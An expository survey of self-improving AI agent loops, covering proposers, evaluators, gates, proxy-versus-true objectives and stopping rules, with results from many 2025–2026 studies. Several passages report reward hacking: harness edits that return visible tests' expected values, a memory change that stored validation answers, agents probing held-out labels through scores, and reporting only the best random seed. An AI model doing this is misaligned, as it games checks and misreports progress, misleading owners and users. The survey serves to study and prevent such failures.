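# Stopping rules and proxy gaming in self-improving AI agents

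## The parts of a self-improvement loop

A self-improving AI agent is a program built around a language model that changes some part of itself or of its work, measures the result, keeps the change if the measurement is favorable, and repeats the process from there. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) require that such a process run without ongoing human correction and that each round build on the results of earlier ones. Because nobody checks each round, rules fixed in advance must determine which changes are kept and when the process ends. Those rules usually rest on a score, which can rise for reasons that have little to do with the agent getting better.

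Much of the work since 2026 leaves the language model unchanged and modifies the software around it, called the harness. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) divides a harness into four parts: the code that assembles what the model reads at each turn, the code that controls how long the model keeps working and when it changes approach, the interface through which it runs commands and edits files, and the checks that run before it can declare a task finished.

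A coding agent might rewrite its own harness while its model stays fixed. Its owner gives it development tasks, which are ordinary bug reports with a code repository attached. The agent can inspect everything that went wrong on these tasks, down to the failing test and the command that caused it, and it uses those failures to write a change to its harness. The new harness then attempts a separate set of 200 evaluation tasks, and its score determines whether the change stays. The score is the share of tasks it passes, so each task is worth half a percentage point. The owner uses both sets only as a means to get an agent that helps real users, whose repositories are in neither set.

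### The loop in pseudocode

```
incumbent       = starting version
incumbent_score = evaluate(incumbent)
history         = empty

loop:
    feedback  = failures of incumbent on the development tasks
    candidate = propose(incumbent, feedback, history)
    score     = evaluate(candidate)
    decision  = gate(score, incumbent_score)
    if decision is "accept":
        incumbent       = candidate
        incumbent_score = score
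    add (candidate, score, decision) to history
    if stop(history): return incumbent
```

A round is one pass through the loop. The incumbent is the version the loop currently holds, and the candidate is a proposed replacement.

The proposer, usually a language model, receives the incumbent, some feedback on how it fails and a record of what earlier rounds tried, and returns a candidate. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest real counterpart to the coding agent above, a system tested with three models. Its proposer is the same model that solves the tasks. It receives the editable parts of its harness, failures grouped by cause, behaviours worth preserving and summaries of past edits. It returns several distinct edits at once, each with a note on the failure it targets and what it might break. The edits are small. One that survived for MiniMax M2.5 added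 an instruction to create the required output file early and improve it afterwards; another added an instruction, triggered after 50 tool messages, to stop repeating a failed path.

The evaluator takes a candidate and a set of tasks and returns a score. Many graders also return other information. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), the grader returns the task score and a test log or explanation. The gate needs only the score, but the proposer can learn a lot from the log, which is one reason to treat feedback and selection as separate signals.

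The gate accepts or rejects a candidate by comparing its scores with the incumbent's. The simplest gate accepts any candidate with a higher score. Self-Harness uses a stricter gate, which requires a candidate to pass at least as many tasks as the incumbent on each of two task sets and more on at least one. If several edits pass the gate in the same round, the system merges them. In the published algorithm, the merged harness becomes the next incumbent without going through the gate, so two edits that each did well alone could in principle interfere with each other.

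Finally, the stopping rule receives the history and returns "continue" or "stop". In Self-Harness it is a counter that runs out after a preset number of rounds. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) lists a stalled score and an exhausted budget as typical conditions. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) recommends that every loop name the state in which it ended (success, nothing to do, blocked, stalled, exhausted), so that an exhausted budget is never mistaken for success. Stopping gets less attention than the other parts. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes self-improvement methods by nine design settings, including who proposes a change, where feedback comes from and what the acceptance criterion is, but none of the nine is a stopping rule. In the paper's formula, the rounds run 0, 1,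 2 and onwards.

A self-improvement loop does not guarantee improvement. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a round as generating candidates, selecting one and committing it. An accepted change has passed the gate, but the paper explicitly does not assume that the change makes the system more capable or safer.

### What a loop can change

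The same skeleton fits loops that change very different things.

- A single answer. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, as Akhbari describes it, evolves a program for one problem, such as multiplying matrices faster, against an objective that the user supplies.
- A prompt or harness. GEPA, in the account of Zhou and colleagues, uses records of past runs to propose revised instructions for a system and evaluates them before keeping any.
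- The agent's own code. The system that Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built is a coding agent that edits its own code repository, including the tools with which it will make its next edit.
- Model weights. SEAL, also in Zhou and colleagues' survey, has a model write its own training material, fine-tunes the model on it, and uses the updated model's task performance as the reward for writing better material.

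The line between a harness and an agent's own code is blurry, since a harness is also code. The practical difference is how much the agent may edit. Self-Harness confines edits to declared slots in one definition file. The Darwin Gödel Machine lets the agent edit the whole repository, but not the outer procedure that picks which version to modify next.

A clearer distinction is between improving a single answer and improving anything else. If the evaluator measures one problem properly, a better answer to it doesn't have to help with any other problem. A changed harness, codebase or set of weights stays in use for tasks nobody has seen yet, so the tasks used for scoring are only a sample of what matters. The Darwin Gödel Machine rests on the further assumption that a better score on coding benchmarks also means a better ability to modify itself, because self-modification is a coding task.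 Over 80 rounds, its score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, rose from 20% to 50%. Its designers call benchmark gains "necessary but insufficient" as indicators of general progress.

### The true objective and its proxy

Write J(h) for the true objective, the thing the owner wants from version h. For the coding agent, let J be the share of real user requests that it handles to the user's lasting satisfaction. Write P(h) for the proxy, the measurable stand-in, here the share of the 200 evaluation tasks that h passes. The gap is

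P(h) − J(h),

and it is positive when the score flatters the agent. Akhbari defines a similar gap as an absolute value and notes that in practice nobody can compute true quality. The sign is worth keeping, because a loop that selects on P will tend to pick versions for which P is too high.

The gap has two sources, and one more quantity separates them. Let P̄(h) be the pass rate that the same grader would report if h could attempt every task in the population from which the 200 came. Then

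P − J = (P − P̄) + (P̄ − J).

The first bracket is sampling error, which shrinks as the evaluation set grows. The second is a systematic difference between what the grader rewards and what the owner wants, and adding more tasks of the same kind will not shrink it. Shah and Kathrotia define the goal of harness improvement as maximising the expected verdict over the whole distribution of tasks, within a token budget, rather than the score on a small development set. That addresses the first bracket. But the verdict in their formula still comes from an automatic verifier, so they maximise P̄, which equals J only if passing the verifier is all the owner wants.

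Suppose the coding agent accepts an edit that lifts it from 120 passes to 124. If P̄ has not risen, the four extra passes were due to chance and the edit is a false promotion. But P̄ may have risen while J has not, for example because the edit tells the agent to look up the values that the visible tests expect and return exactly those. This is reward hacking, which means raising the proxy in a way that does not serve the true objective. The agent need not intend it. Testing on two thousand fresh evaluation tasks would probably expose the false promotion, but the hack would still look like a solid gain.

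Selection can go wrong when the gap between P and J differs between versions, because P can then put two of them in the wrong order. A large gap is harmless if it is the same for every version. For example, if P overstated J by exactly 14 points each time, choosing by P would be the same as choosing by J.

### When a proxy cannot mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this point about order into a definition. In words, a proxy is unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true objective. In symbols, for a set Π of possible behaviours (policies, in the language of reinforcement learning), P and J are unhackable on Π if there is no pair π, π′ in Π with

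P(π) < P(π′) and J(π) > J(π′).

The definition allows ties, so two policies may have the same value of P but different values of J, or the reverse. Both quantities are expected values, so the definition covers the systematic gap between them and excludes differences due to chance in sampling.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot cleaning a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner when clean. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because whenever it ranks one set of clean rooms above another, the owner values the first set at least as much. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together, which the owner values twice as much. Both proxies leave out rooms the owner values, and it is hard to tell at a glance which omission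 is dangerous.

If Π contains every policy that chooses its actions at random, with any probabilities, a pair of rewards can be unhackable only if both rank the policies in the same order or one gives every policy the same expected reward. This is because expected reward is a linear function of how often a policy visits each situation and takes each action there. When two linear functions point in different directions, some change in those frequencies raises one and lowers the other, and a rich enough set of policies allows that change. The result still holds if Π contains only near-optimal policies. For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that useful unhackable proxies always exist. A loop that tries a few hundred harnesses may be closer to the finite case, but the theorem shows only that such proxies exist, and nobody picks a test suite by checking that it is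 one.

Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict". It counts a pair as hackable even if no search would ever find the offending policy, and a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead starts from a base policy, requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under that policy, and defines reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward below the base policy's level. The two definitions give different results for a loop whose J climbs from 0.30 to 0.50 and then falls to 0.35 while P keeps rising. P and J rank the late versions in opposite orders, so the pair is hackable under the first definition. But the final agent still has a higher J than the starting agent, so if the starting agent is the base policy, no hacking has occurred under the second.

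### Three meanings of convergence

People who say that a loop has converged may mean one of three things. The incumbent artefact may have stopped changing from round to round. The score P may have risen by no more than some small amount over the last several rounds. Or there may be no single edit available that would improve the true objective J, meaning that J(h′) ≤ J(h) for every version h′ that the proposer could reach from h in one edit. Owners hope only for the third, but a loop cannot check it because it cannot measure J.

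In a hypothetical example, a coding agent's harness has two switches. One makes the agent retry failed commands, and the other makes it preserve function names that the rest of the user's code relies on. The evaluation tests exercise only the function named in the bug report, so the second switch has no effect on the score, even though turning it off could break the user's code.

| Retries commands | Preserves names | P | J |
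|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| yes | no | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| no | yes | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| yes | yes | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The loop starts in the first row and accepts only edits that raise the score, P. It turns on retries, and P rises to 0.50. It then tries preserving names, but P stays at 0.50, so the gate rejects the edit. The gate also rejects turning retries off again. No untried edits remain, so the harness will never change again and P will stay at 0.50. However, J is 0.38, and one of the rejected edits would have raised it to 0.45.

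The proxy in this table is unhackable because it never ranks two versions in the wrong order. Its only error is to tie versions that J scores differently. Skalse's condition therefore protects a loop from going backwards, but not from stopping early.

Either of the first two senses can also hold without the other. If the gate accepted ties, the agent could switch name preservation on and off forever with P fixed at 0.50. An unchanged harness can also score differently on two runs because language models give varying outputs, which is why Zhang and colleagues ran each Self-Harness candidate twice. Some loops use other criteria. The loop in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (2026) stops when its set of hard tasks stabilizes between rounds, and in *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) the model may output a statement that it has converged.

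Even the third sense is weaker than it sounds, because it depends on which changes are available. A version that no single edit can improve might still be two edits away from a much better one, if the first edit makes it worse. For this reason, the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of earlier versions and can branch from any of them, including low scorers. In its SWE-bench run, the score dropped below the parent's at rounds 4 and 56, and the search continued along that path to an agent that outscored all its predecessors. A gate that required a higher score every round would have discarded both steps.

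## Feedback for refinement and scores for selection

A self-improvement loop measures its versions for two purposes, refinement and selection. The refinement signal is the feedback that the proposer reads to work out what went wrong and how to fix it. The selection signal is the score that the gate compares to check whether the fix worked. Both signals can come from the same run of the same tests, so they are easy to confuse. The difference matters because a proposer that has read the details of a test can write a change that passes that test but helps nowhere else.

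The refinement signal is usually text. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan et al., 2025) draws it from two sources. The execution trace is what the language model wrote while it worked, including its reasoning and tool calls. The evaluation trace is the grader's intermediate output, such as the compiler error behind a score of 0. A language model reads both, works out which instruction probably caused the failure, and rewrites it. The coding agent's score of 120 tasks out of 200 doesn't indicate what to change, but a trace might show that it edited the right function and never ran the tests, which suggests adding an instruction to run them.

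The selection signal has to rank two versions correctly, but it doesn't have to explain why one is better. The Gödel Machine, a theoretical design for a self-improving program, required a proof that a change would help. Zhang and colleagues considered this impractical, so their Darwin Gödel Machine uses benchmark results as evidence instead.

One score is usually enough to accept or reject a change, but some loops keep several. GEPA records every candidate's score on every validation task and discards candidates that another one matches or beats on every task. It then randomly picks one of the rest to edit next, favouring those that lead on many tasks. A prompt with a mediocre average can therefore get further edits if it is the best at a few hard tasks. On four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always editing the top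 scorer.

### Where the information goes

When feedback and scores come from separate data, the proposer reads failures on the development tasks and writes a candidate, and the evaluator scores that candidate on tasks the proposer has never seen. In the first round, the evaluation tasks cannot have influenced the candidate, so its score is an unbiased estimate of P̄, the pass rate over the whole population of tasks.

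The loop records each score in a history that the proposer reads, so a little information reaches the proposer from the second round on. A score on 200 tasks takes one of 201 values, so it carries less than 8 bits. A list of which tasks passed would carry up to 200 bits, and error traces carry far more, sometimes including the expected answers. The decision to accept or reject carries a single bit, so some gates return only that decision.

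An agent can work out correct answers even when it receives only a score. Akhbari describes agents that submitted both possible labels for a held-out example and compared the scores. The higher score revealed the correct label, so the agents had turned a score meant for selection into feedback for refinement.

When feedback and scores come from the same tasks, the proposer has already read the tasks used to score its work. The score then reflects both how much the change helps in general and how well it fits those particular tasks. In the extreme case, a harness that contains the answers to all 200 tasks scores 100% while P̄ does not change. Testing on fresh tasks from the same population would reveal this. A larger evaluation set helps only if the proposer can't memorise it too.

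Some arrangements fall in between. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) introduces a statistical gate called TRUST. In its main experiments, each round draws 40 examples from a pool of 200 validation examples to test a candidate, then returns them to the pool. The proposer sees only aggregate results from finished rounds, so it must commit to a candidate before the current round's results exist. But the same examples can be drawn again, and what the proposer learned from them earlier can still shape later candidates.

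### Twenty examples for both jobs

In an appendix, Gao and colleagues ran a stress test that removed most of this separation. It used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The score, Joint F1, rewards both a correct answer and a correct list of the sentences that support it. The loop used the same 20 examples to propose and validate changes, and another 100 only for testing. In each round, the proposer could change how the harness chose paragraphs to show the model, or what it kept in memory. The greedy gate accepted any change that raised the score on the 20 shared examples. The researchers ran the loop five times with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, using a different random seed and data split each time.

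The loop accepted changes that scored higher, and the mean validation gain reached 24.44 points. The mean test gain peaked at 5.06 points after round 1 but fell to −2.15 points by round 10, leaving the agent slightly worse than it was at the start.

For example, after the harness failed a validation question about a Lady Gaga remix album, one accepted change from the proposer stored the full question in memory with its correct answer and supporting sentences. When the question came up again, the harness found the stored copy, and the score on that question rose from 0 to 1.

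The memory also matched other questions that shared a word with the stored one. A test question about the debut album of a South Korean boy group retrieved it through the word "album". Retrieving a memory made the harness select paragraphs differently and keep fewer of them, and it dropped the paragraph about who had formed the group. The model still gave the right answer but cited the wrong sentence, so its Joint F1 on that question fell from 1 to 0. Across the test set, this one change lowered the mean from 54.55% to 48.00%, with lower scores on thirteen questions and higher scores on none.

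Memorising answers alone would have left the test score flat. The score fell because the memory also worsened answers to other questions, and the gate couldn't detect this as long as gains on the memorised questions outweighed the losses.

The stress test is good evidence that validation and test scores can move in opposite directions, but it has no comparison run in which only the sharing changes, so we can't tell how much of the damage came from sharing the data. With only twenty examples, a greedy gate would accept some lucky changes even with separate data. In the main HotpotQA experiment with the same model, the greedy gate finished 7.87 points above its starting test score after 30 rounds. However, that experiment started from a harness that instructed the model to answer with the first title it was shown, which left a lot of easy improvements.

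### Selecting on held-out tasks

The usual remedy is to hide the selection tasks from the proposer. *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong, 2026) describes RSEA, a system built around this rule. RSEA keeps the model's weights fixed and evolves the notes that precede each task: a short strategy, a list of skills and a playbook of procedures. In each round, the agent attempts the tasks in an "evolve" set, and the model rewrites the notes after reading a sample of successes and failures. RSEA then tests the new notes on a separate validation set.

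RSEA applies two thresholds to the result. The new notes replace the working version if they score at least as well, which lets the search keep moving when changes don't improve the score. They replace the saved version, which the system returns at the end, only if they beat the best score so far. The saved version starts as an empty set of notes, so the system returns the unmodified agent if no notes beat it.

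Nguyen and colleagues tested the value of the split on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form.

| Version | Score on the tasks used for selection | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified agent | not reported | 63.6% |
| Selected on the evolve set | 100% | 66.7% |
| Selected on held-out tasks | not reported | 67.3% |

They describe the drop from 100% to 66.7% as severe overfitting, and anyone who relied on the 100% score would have been badly misled. But held-out selection improved the test result by only 0.6 points, so choosing a version by the inflated score did little harm.

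The stronger evidence for checking changes comes from WebShop, a simulated online store. Every set of notes that RSEA produced did worse on validation than no notes, so it returned the empty set and performed like the unmodified agent. Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method that rewrites its notes with no held-out check, scored 0.136, while the unmodified agent scored 0.429. RSEA and Dynamic Cheatsheet also write their notes differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the held-out check.

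Held-out selection doesn't guarantee a real gain either. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service, RSEA's validation score rose from 0.20 to 0.36 over the run, but on 60 test tasks it scored 40.0%, while the unmodified agent scored 41.7%. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their gate guarantees safety on the validation set but, when that set is small, not on every test.

GEPA divides its training data in a similar way but checks candidates twice. It draws a small batch from a feedback set, lets the proposer read everything that happened on those tasks, and tests the edited prompt on the same batch. This first check favors the edited prompt, because the proposer has just seen the tasks, but it takes little compute and filters out edits that don't help even there. GEPA then scores the prompts that pass on a separate validation set, and uses those scores to choose which prompts to edit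 further and which one to return at the end.

For some jobs, Agrawal and colleagues deliberately put every task in both sets. They used GEPA with GPT-4o to write faster GPU code for 35 tasks, and the share of programs that beat the standard PyTorch version rose from close to 0% to above 20%. Overfitting to those 35 tasks did no harm because the programs themselves were the intended product.

### Cheap scores and self-reported scores

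The selection signal is often a quick stand-in even for the benchmark. If each candidate is a recipe for training a machine-learning model, a full evaluation requires fully training the model, which can take hours. *ArchPilot* (2025) describes a system that instead trains each candidate once through 10% of the training data and combines several quick measurements into one score. Some candidates go on to full training, and the system uses their results to adjust the weight of each quick measurement.

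A short training run can rank candidates in the wrong order. Suppose recipe A learns fast and levels off, while recipe B learns slowly and ends up better. A might have 70% accuracy and B 65% after a tenth of the training, but 80% and 85% at the end. A gate that uses only the short run will choose A, and repeating the short run with more random seeds won't help, because the error isn't due to chance.

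*A-Evolve-Training* (2026) reports a case in which an internal metric stopped being informative about the external target. An autonomous loop was using the metric to adjust the later stages of training of a 30-billion-parameter model. In later rounds, the internal metric reached record highs while the external score stayed between 0.84 and 0.85. The loop then reduced the weight of the subject area that had looked weakest. The internal score for that area fell, but the external score did not. After that, the loop looked for changes that might lower the internal metric while raising the external score, and it discounted internal gains that failed an external check. This correction was sensible, but it made the external score part of the selection signal, so it was no longer an independent test.

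Candidates that report their own metrics cause a different problem. Suppose recipe C has a true error of 0.20 and measures it on a random sample of the data. Recipe D has a true error of 0.25, but its code removes noisy records before measuring and reports 0.18. The gate picks D, although nobody has cheated and both numbers are correct for the data used. Akhbari describes a related habit among research agents of privately running a method with many random seeds and sharing only the best result. If results across seeds are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will beat the method's true average by about 1.5 points.

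In *Adaptive Proxy Evaluation for Autonomously Improving ML Agents*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Baskaran, Hebbar and colleagues proposed an external layer that evaluates every candidate under identical conditions, so that candidates don't measure themselves. The layer starts with evaluations that take little compute, while the search is still exploring very different ideas, and moves to more faithful ones as the search converges. This makes sense because late candidates tend to be close in quality, so a small error in the score is more likely to reverse their order. An incumbent scored with the early evaluations therefore needs a new score before it can be compared fairly with a later candidate.

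The evidence so far is thin. Baskaran and colleagues report a single run on one task, predicting the pressure in a medical ventilator. The system reached a mean absolute error of 0.1354 within 12 hours, which they call better than all earlier methods, but one run can't establish how much of the result came from the evaluation layer.

### Loops that edit their own improvement procedure

If a loop can rewrite its own proposer, it matters a great deal whether it can also rewrite its evaluator. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta and several universities, extends the Darwin Gödel Machine, which used a fixed, hand-written prompt to turn past results into instructions for the next self-edit. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which solves tasks, and a meta agent, which edits the whole program, including itself. The paper specifies what the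 program could and could not change in the main experiments.

| Open to editing | Fixed |
|---|---|
| Prompts and the parsing of outputs | The evaluator |
| Tools, memory and logging | The task data |
| Error handling and control flow | The underlying language model |
| The number and order of model calls | The number of rounds |
| The meta agent's own procedure | The rule for choosing which version to edit next |

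A hyperagent could therefore change how it used the refinement signal, but not how the loop computed the selection signal or acted on it. Some edits changed how it used the refinement signal by adding code to track scores across versions and a memory for conclusions about them. In one stored note, a hyperagent compared a paper-reviewing version that was 63% accurate but rejected too many papers with a more balanced version that was 61% accurate, and suggested combining their strengths.

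The selection signal in this system sets odds instead of deciding whether a version survives. As in the Darwin Gödel Machine, working versions stay in an archive, and the loop picks parents for the next edits with a probability proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − m))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where α is the version's score, m is the average of the three best scores, and n is the number of working descendants it has already produced directly. A version that scores 0.10 below m gets 0.27 from the first factor, against 0.50 for one that scores exactly m, so weaker versions still get edited. The scores are partly cheap ones. In coding, each version attempts 10 tasks first and goes on to 50 more only if it does well enough; otherwise it counts as having failed the rest.

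For predicting whether a conference would accept a paper, Zhang and colleagues used a separate validation set for selection because they expected AI judges to overfit more easily. For coding, they used the training tasks for both refinement and selection. The median coding score rose from 14.0% to 34.0% on 50 training tasks and from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark, where most tasks were new. Almost all of the gain carried over, in sharp contrast to the TRUST stress test. The larger number of tasks may explain this, and so may the edits, which changed general-purpose code instead of storing answers, but the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

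The original Darwin Gödel Machine shared even more. For SWE-bench tasks, its fixed prompt showed the benchmark's private tests and their results to the model that planned the next self-edit. The agent solving a task never saw those tests. The prompt's request for improvements that were not specific to any one issue was the only safeguard against carrying details of the tests into the next version of the agent.

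Preventing a hyperagent from editing its evaluator stops it from changing its own score, but it can still learn to exploit the evaluator. Zhang and colleagues also hid the test tasks until the final evaluation. They note that this prevents test leaks but does not rule out gaming of the training score. In a side experiment, they let hyperagents edit the rule for choosing parents. The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* reports that the resulting rules beat random choice but fell short of the hand-designed one.

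### What separation costs

Dividing the data leaves fewer tasks for each purpose. RSEA had 30 development tasks on ALFWorld to split between writing notes and validating them, so one task moved the validation score by more than 3 points. For the coding agent with a pass rate of 60%, cutting the evaluation set from 200 tasks to 100 would raise the standard error of the score from about 3.5 points to 4.9. Separate validation also takes computing time. GEPA needed between 79 and 737 runs on training tasks to reach its best performance, but its total budgets with Qwen3 8B ranged from 1,839 to 7,051 runs, and most of those runs were for validation.

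The proposer also has less information. In one of the TRUST paper's programming experiments, it received counts of earlier failures but not the responses themselves: 21 had contained no code, and 27 had given wrong answers. It proposed telling the model to finish once its program would pass the first example in the problem, and predicted fewer failures of both kinds. On the 40 validation problems, four scores rose and two fell, the mean rose from 60.5% to 64.5%, and the greedy gate accepted the change. On 300 test problems, the mean fell from 75.1% to 67.0%, and the number of responses that the grader couldn't parse rose from 37 to 60. Reading the 21 responses might have shown the proposer why the code was missing. Without them it had to guess, and the validation sample was too small to catch the mistake.

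RSEA and GEPA reduce this drawback by giving the proposer full details of tasks that don't count in the final selection. This works as long as the development tasks contain the same kinds of failure as the evaluation tasks. If only the evaluation set contains repositories with an unusual build system, the coding agent will score lower, but the proposer will have no traces that show why. The owner can move a few of those tasks into the development set, but once the proposer has read them, the owner can no longer use them as unseen tasks for selection.

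## Stopping rules set from outside the loop

The gate determines which changes a loop keeps, but not how long the loop runs. The simplest way to end the loop is to fix a condition before the run, such as a number of rounds, a spending limit or a target score, and apply it mechanically. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends combining four independent exits for an agent loop: confirmation that the goal has been met, a hard cap of typically 20 to 50 steps, a budget limit and a check for lack of progress.

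*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for setting such limits. It treats agents as programs and shows that if proposals can refer to themselves and run for any length of time, no gate that always finishes its check can accept every real improvement and nothing else. This holds even if the proposer can't see the gate. If each evaluation has a time limit and the number of proposals is finite, a gate can accept all improvements and nothing else by checking every proposal, but these are only improvements in P, the limited score it measures, and not necessarily in J.

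Most measurements of stopping rules come from loops that improve a single answer, such as a patch for one bug, because researchers can run hundreds of these loops. Loops that rewrite a harness take much longer, so the measurements are only a rough guide to how stopping rules perform in them.

### Caps on rounds and spending

A round cap ends the loop after N rounds. It is trivial to check and guarantees that the loop stops, but it wastes rounds on easy jobs and cuts hard ones short.

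In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) measured the harm from cutting runs short. They recorded about 6,000 runs of eight open models on SWE-bench Verified, a curated subset of SWE-bench, and scored intermediate patches with hidden tests. A rule that only ends a run can't change what happened before that point, so they could work out what each rule would have submitted, and at what cost, without running the model again.

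One of these rules, which Pengfei Gao and Chao Peng proposed, caps each run at the 75th percentile of the lengths of unrestricted runs. It saved 13–21% of the cost but lost 8–16 percentage points of solved tasks. Much of the loss came from discarding unfinished work. When runs that hit the cap submitted whatever patch they had, the loss was at most 4.3 points for the same saving. These figures use the paper's older scoring method, which sometimes counted a finished patch as empty. A self-improvement loop avoids this loss because it can always return its current best version.

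A cap also works badly if the agent doesn't know how close it is to the limit. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) limited agents to 120 commands and found that, without a running count, they tended to use all 120 exploring and submit nothing. It therefore added the count to the output of every command.

A budget cap ends the loop when it has used a set amount of tokens, time or money. It differs from a round cap because later turns usually cost more, as the agent rereads its growing record at each turn. *TurnCost* (2026) estimates that the cost of a coding run grows with the number of turns to the power 1.23, so doubling the turns multiplies the cost by about 2.3. The data exclude runs that hit their iteration limit, so the longest runs are missing. A proposer that reads the full history of a self-improvement loop would also cost more to run as that history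 grows.

*CodeClash* (2025), a benchmark in which models edit competing codebases, allows 30 turns and $1 per round. Models almost never reached the cost limit, but some often ran out of turns.

Neither cap measures what the owner gets for the money. Macedo suggests tracking the cost per accepted change, which would be $25 if a loop spent $200 and its gate accepted eight changes. A rising figure may mean that improvements are getting harder to find. However, the measure depends on the gate's accuracy, because a lax gate lowers the figure by accepting false promotions.

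### Target scores

A target rule ends the loop when the score reaches a set level. It needs no extra evaluation, since the loop already computes the score. An owner can set the target too low and miss easy gains, or so high that only a cap ends the loop.

A loop can also reach its target by luck. Suppose the owner of the coding agent sets a target of 70%, but every version the loop tries has a true pass rate of 65%. On 200 fresh tasks, each version has about an 8% chance of scoring 70% or more. Over ten rounds, the chance that at least one version reaches the target is about 56%. Macedo recommends requiring a streak of successes. Requiring two in a row would cut the chance of reaching the target by luck to about 5%.

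Requiring a streak doesn't help when the score measures the wrong thing. Coding agents often write or run their own tests, and a natural rule is to stop the first time those tests pass. Yang and colleagues tried this rule with Qwen3.6-27B. It cut costs by 24–31%, but the share of tasks solved fell by up to 3.9 percentage points.

 

Hidden tests failed in about 30% of the runs where the agent's own tests had passed. The loss from stopping was much smaller than 30 points because further work rarely fixed the failing patches. Under the older scoring method, the rule stopped 414 runs, and 122 of them had a failing patch both when the rule stopped them and at the end of the full run.

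### Patience

A patience rule ends the loop after p rounds in a row without a gain above some margin ε. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026), which describes a loop for training models, declares a plateau at round t when

max(g₍t−w+1₎, …, g₍t₎) < ε,

where g is the gain in a round, divided by the amount of training data added, and w is the length of the window. The rule costs at least p rounds of evaluation after the last gain. Its main weakness is noise.

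Suppose each round tests the incumbent and the candidate on the same 200 fresh tasks, and they get different results on 20% of them. Each of those tasks counts +1 if only the candidate passes and −1 if only the incumbent does, and all other tasks count 0. The variance per task is about 0.20, so the average over 200 tasks has a standard deviation of √(0.20/200), or about 3.2 points. If the candidate is truly 1 point better, its gain is only 0.32 standard deviations above zero. By the normal approximation, the test shows no gain about 38% of the time. Three such candidates in a row all show no gain about 5% of the time.

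A 5% risk adds up when it is repeated over a long loop. The table shows how long a loop with a patience of three rounds and no margin would last on average.

| Candidates | Chance that a round shows no gain | Average rounds before stopping |
|---|---|---|
| All are 1 point better | 38% | 28 |
| One in four is 1 point better, the rest are no better | 47% | 16 |
| None is better | 50% | 14 |

The rule barely distinguishes a loop that still finds improvements from one that has run out of them. In the last row, a gate that accepts any higher score would also make about seven false promotions before the loop stopped.

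Adjusting the settings doesn't solve the problem. With a margin of 2 points, a real 1-point gain falls short 62% of the time, and three such gains in a row all fall short 24% of the time. With a patience of six rounds and no margin, six real gains in a row would all look useless only 0.3% of the time, but a loop that could no longer improve would run for 126 rounds on average before stopping. More data helps, but cutting the 38% chance of missing a real 1-point gain to 5% would take about 5,400 fresh tasks per round.

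*When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026) replaces the fixed window with a statistical test that remains valid no matter how often the loop checks it. After the loop stops, the method estimates when meaningful improvement ended and returns the version from that point, discarding later changes that only looked like gains.

### No-progress detection

Some rules use signs other than the score to detect that a loop is stuck. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists three: identical outputs or files three times in a row, the same error message several times in a row, and edits that shrink towards nothing. These checks take almost no compute, but they can easily be wrong. A timestamp in a file makes otherwise identical results differ, and a loop that alternates between two versions never produces three identical ones in a row. An agent may also see the same error several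 times while it works steadily towards the cause.

Yang and colleagues combined a no-progress check with a target. Their rule ends a run when the agent's tests pass twice on the same patch, meaning the agent has retested without changing anything. In 386 new runs of Qwen3.6-27B, the rule cut the cost by 22.8% and lowered the share of solved tasks by 1.0 percentage point. They had planned in advance to test whether the loss could exceed 2 points, but the data were too noisy to rule that out.

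The effect of such a rule depends on what the agent would have done next. Yang and colleagues write the change in the share of solved tasks as

ΔQ = −r · u · δ,

where r is the share of runs that the rule ends, u is the share of those in which the patch would later have changed, and δ is the average effect of those changes, counting repairs as positive and breakages as negative. They ran Qwen3.6-27B in two harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and SWE-agent. The value of δ was similar in both, at 0.07 and 0.08. But SWE-agent would have changed its patch in 40% of the stopped runs and mini-SWE-agent in only 10%, so the rule cost 2.8 points in the first and 0.3 in the second. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later edits broke more patches than they repaired, and stopping early raised the share of solved tasks by 0.9 points. An owner can measure r and u from ordinary runs, but δ requires hidden tests.

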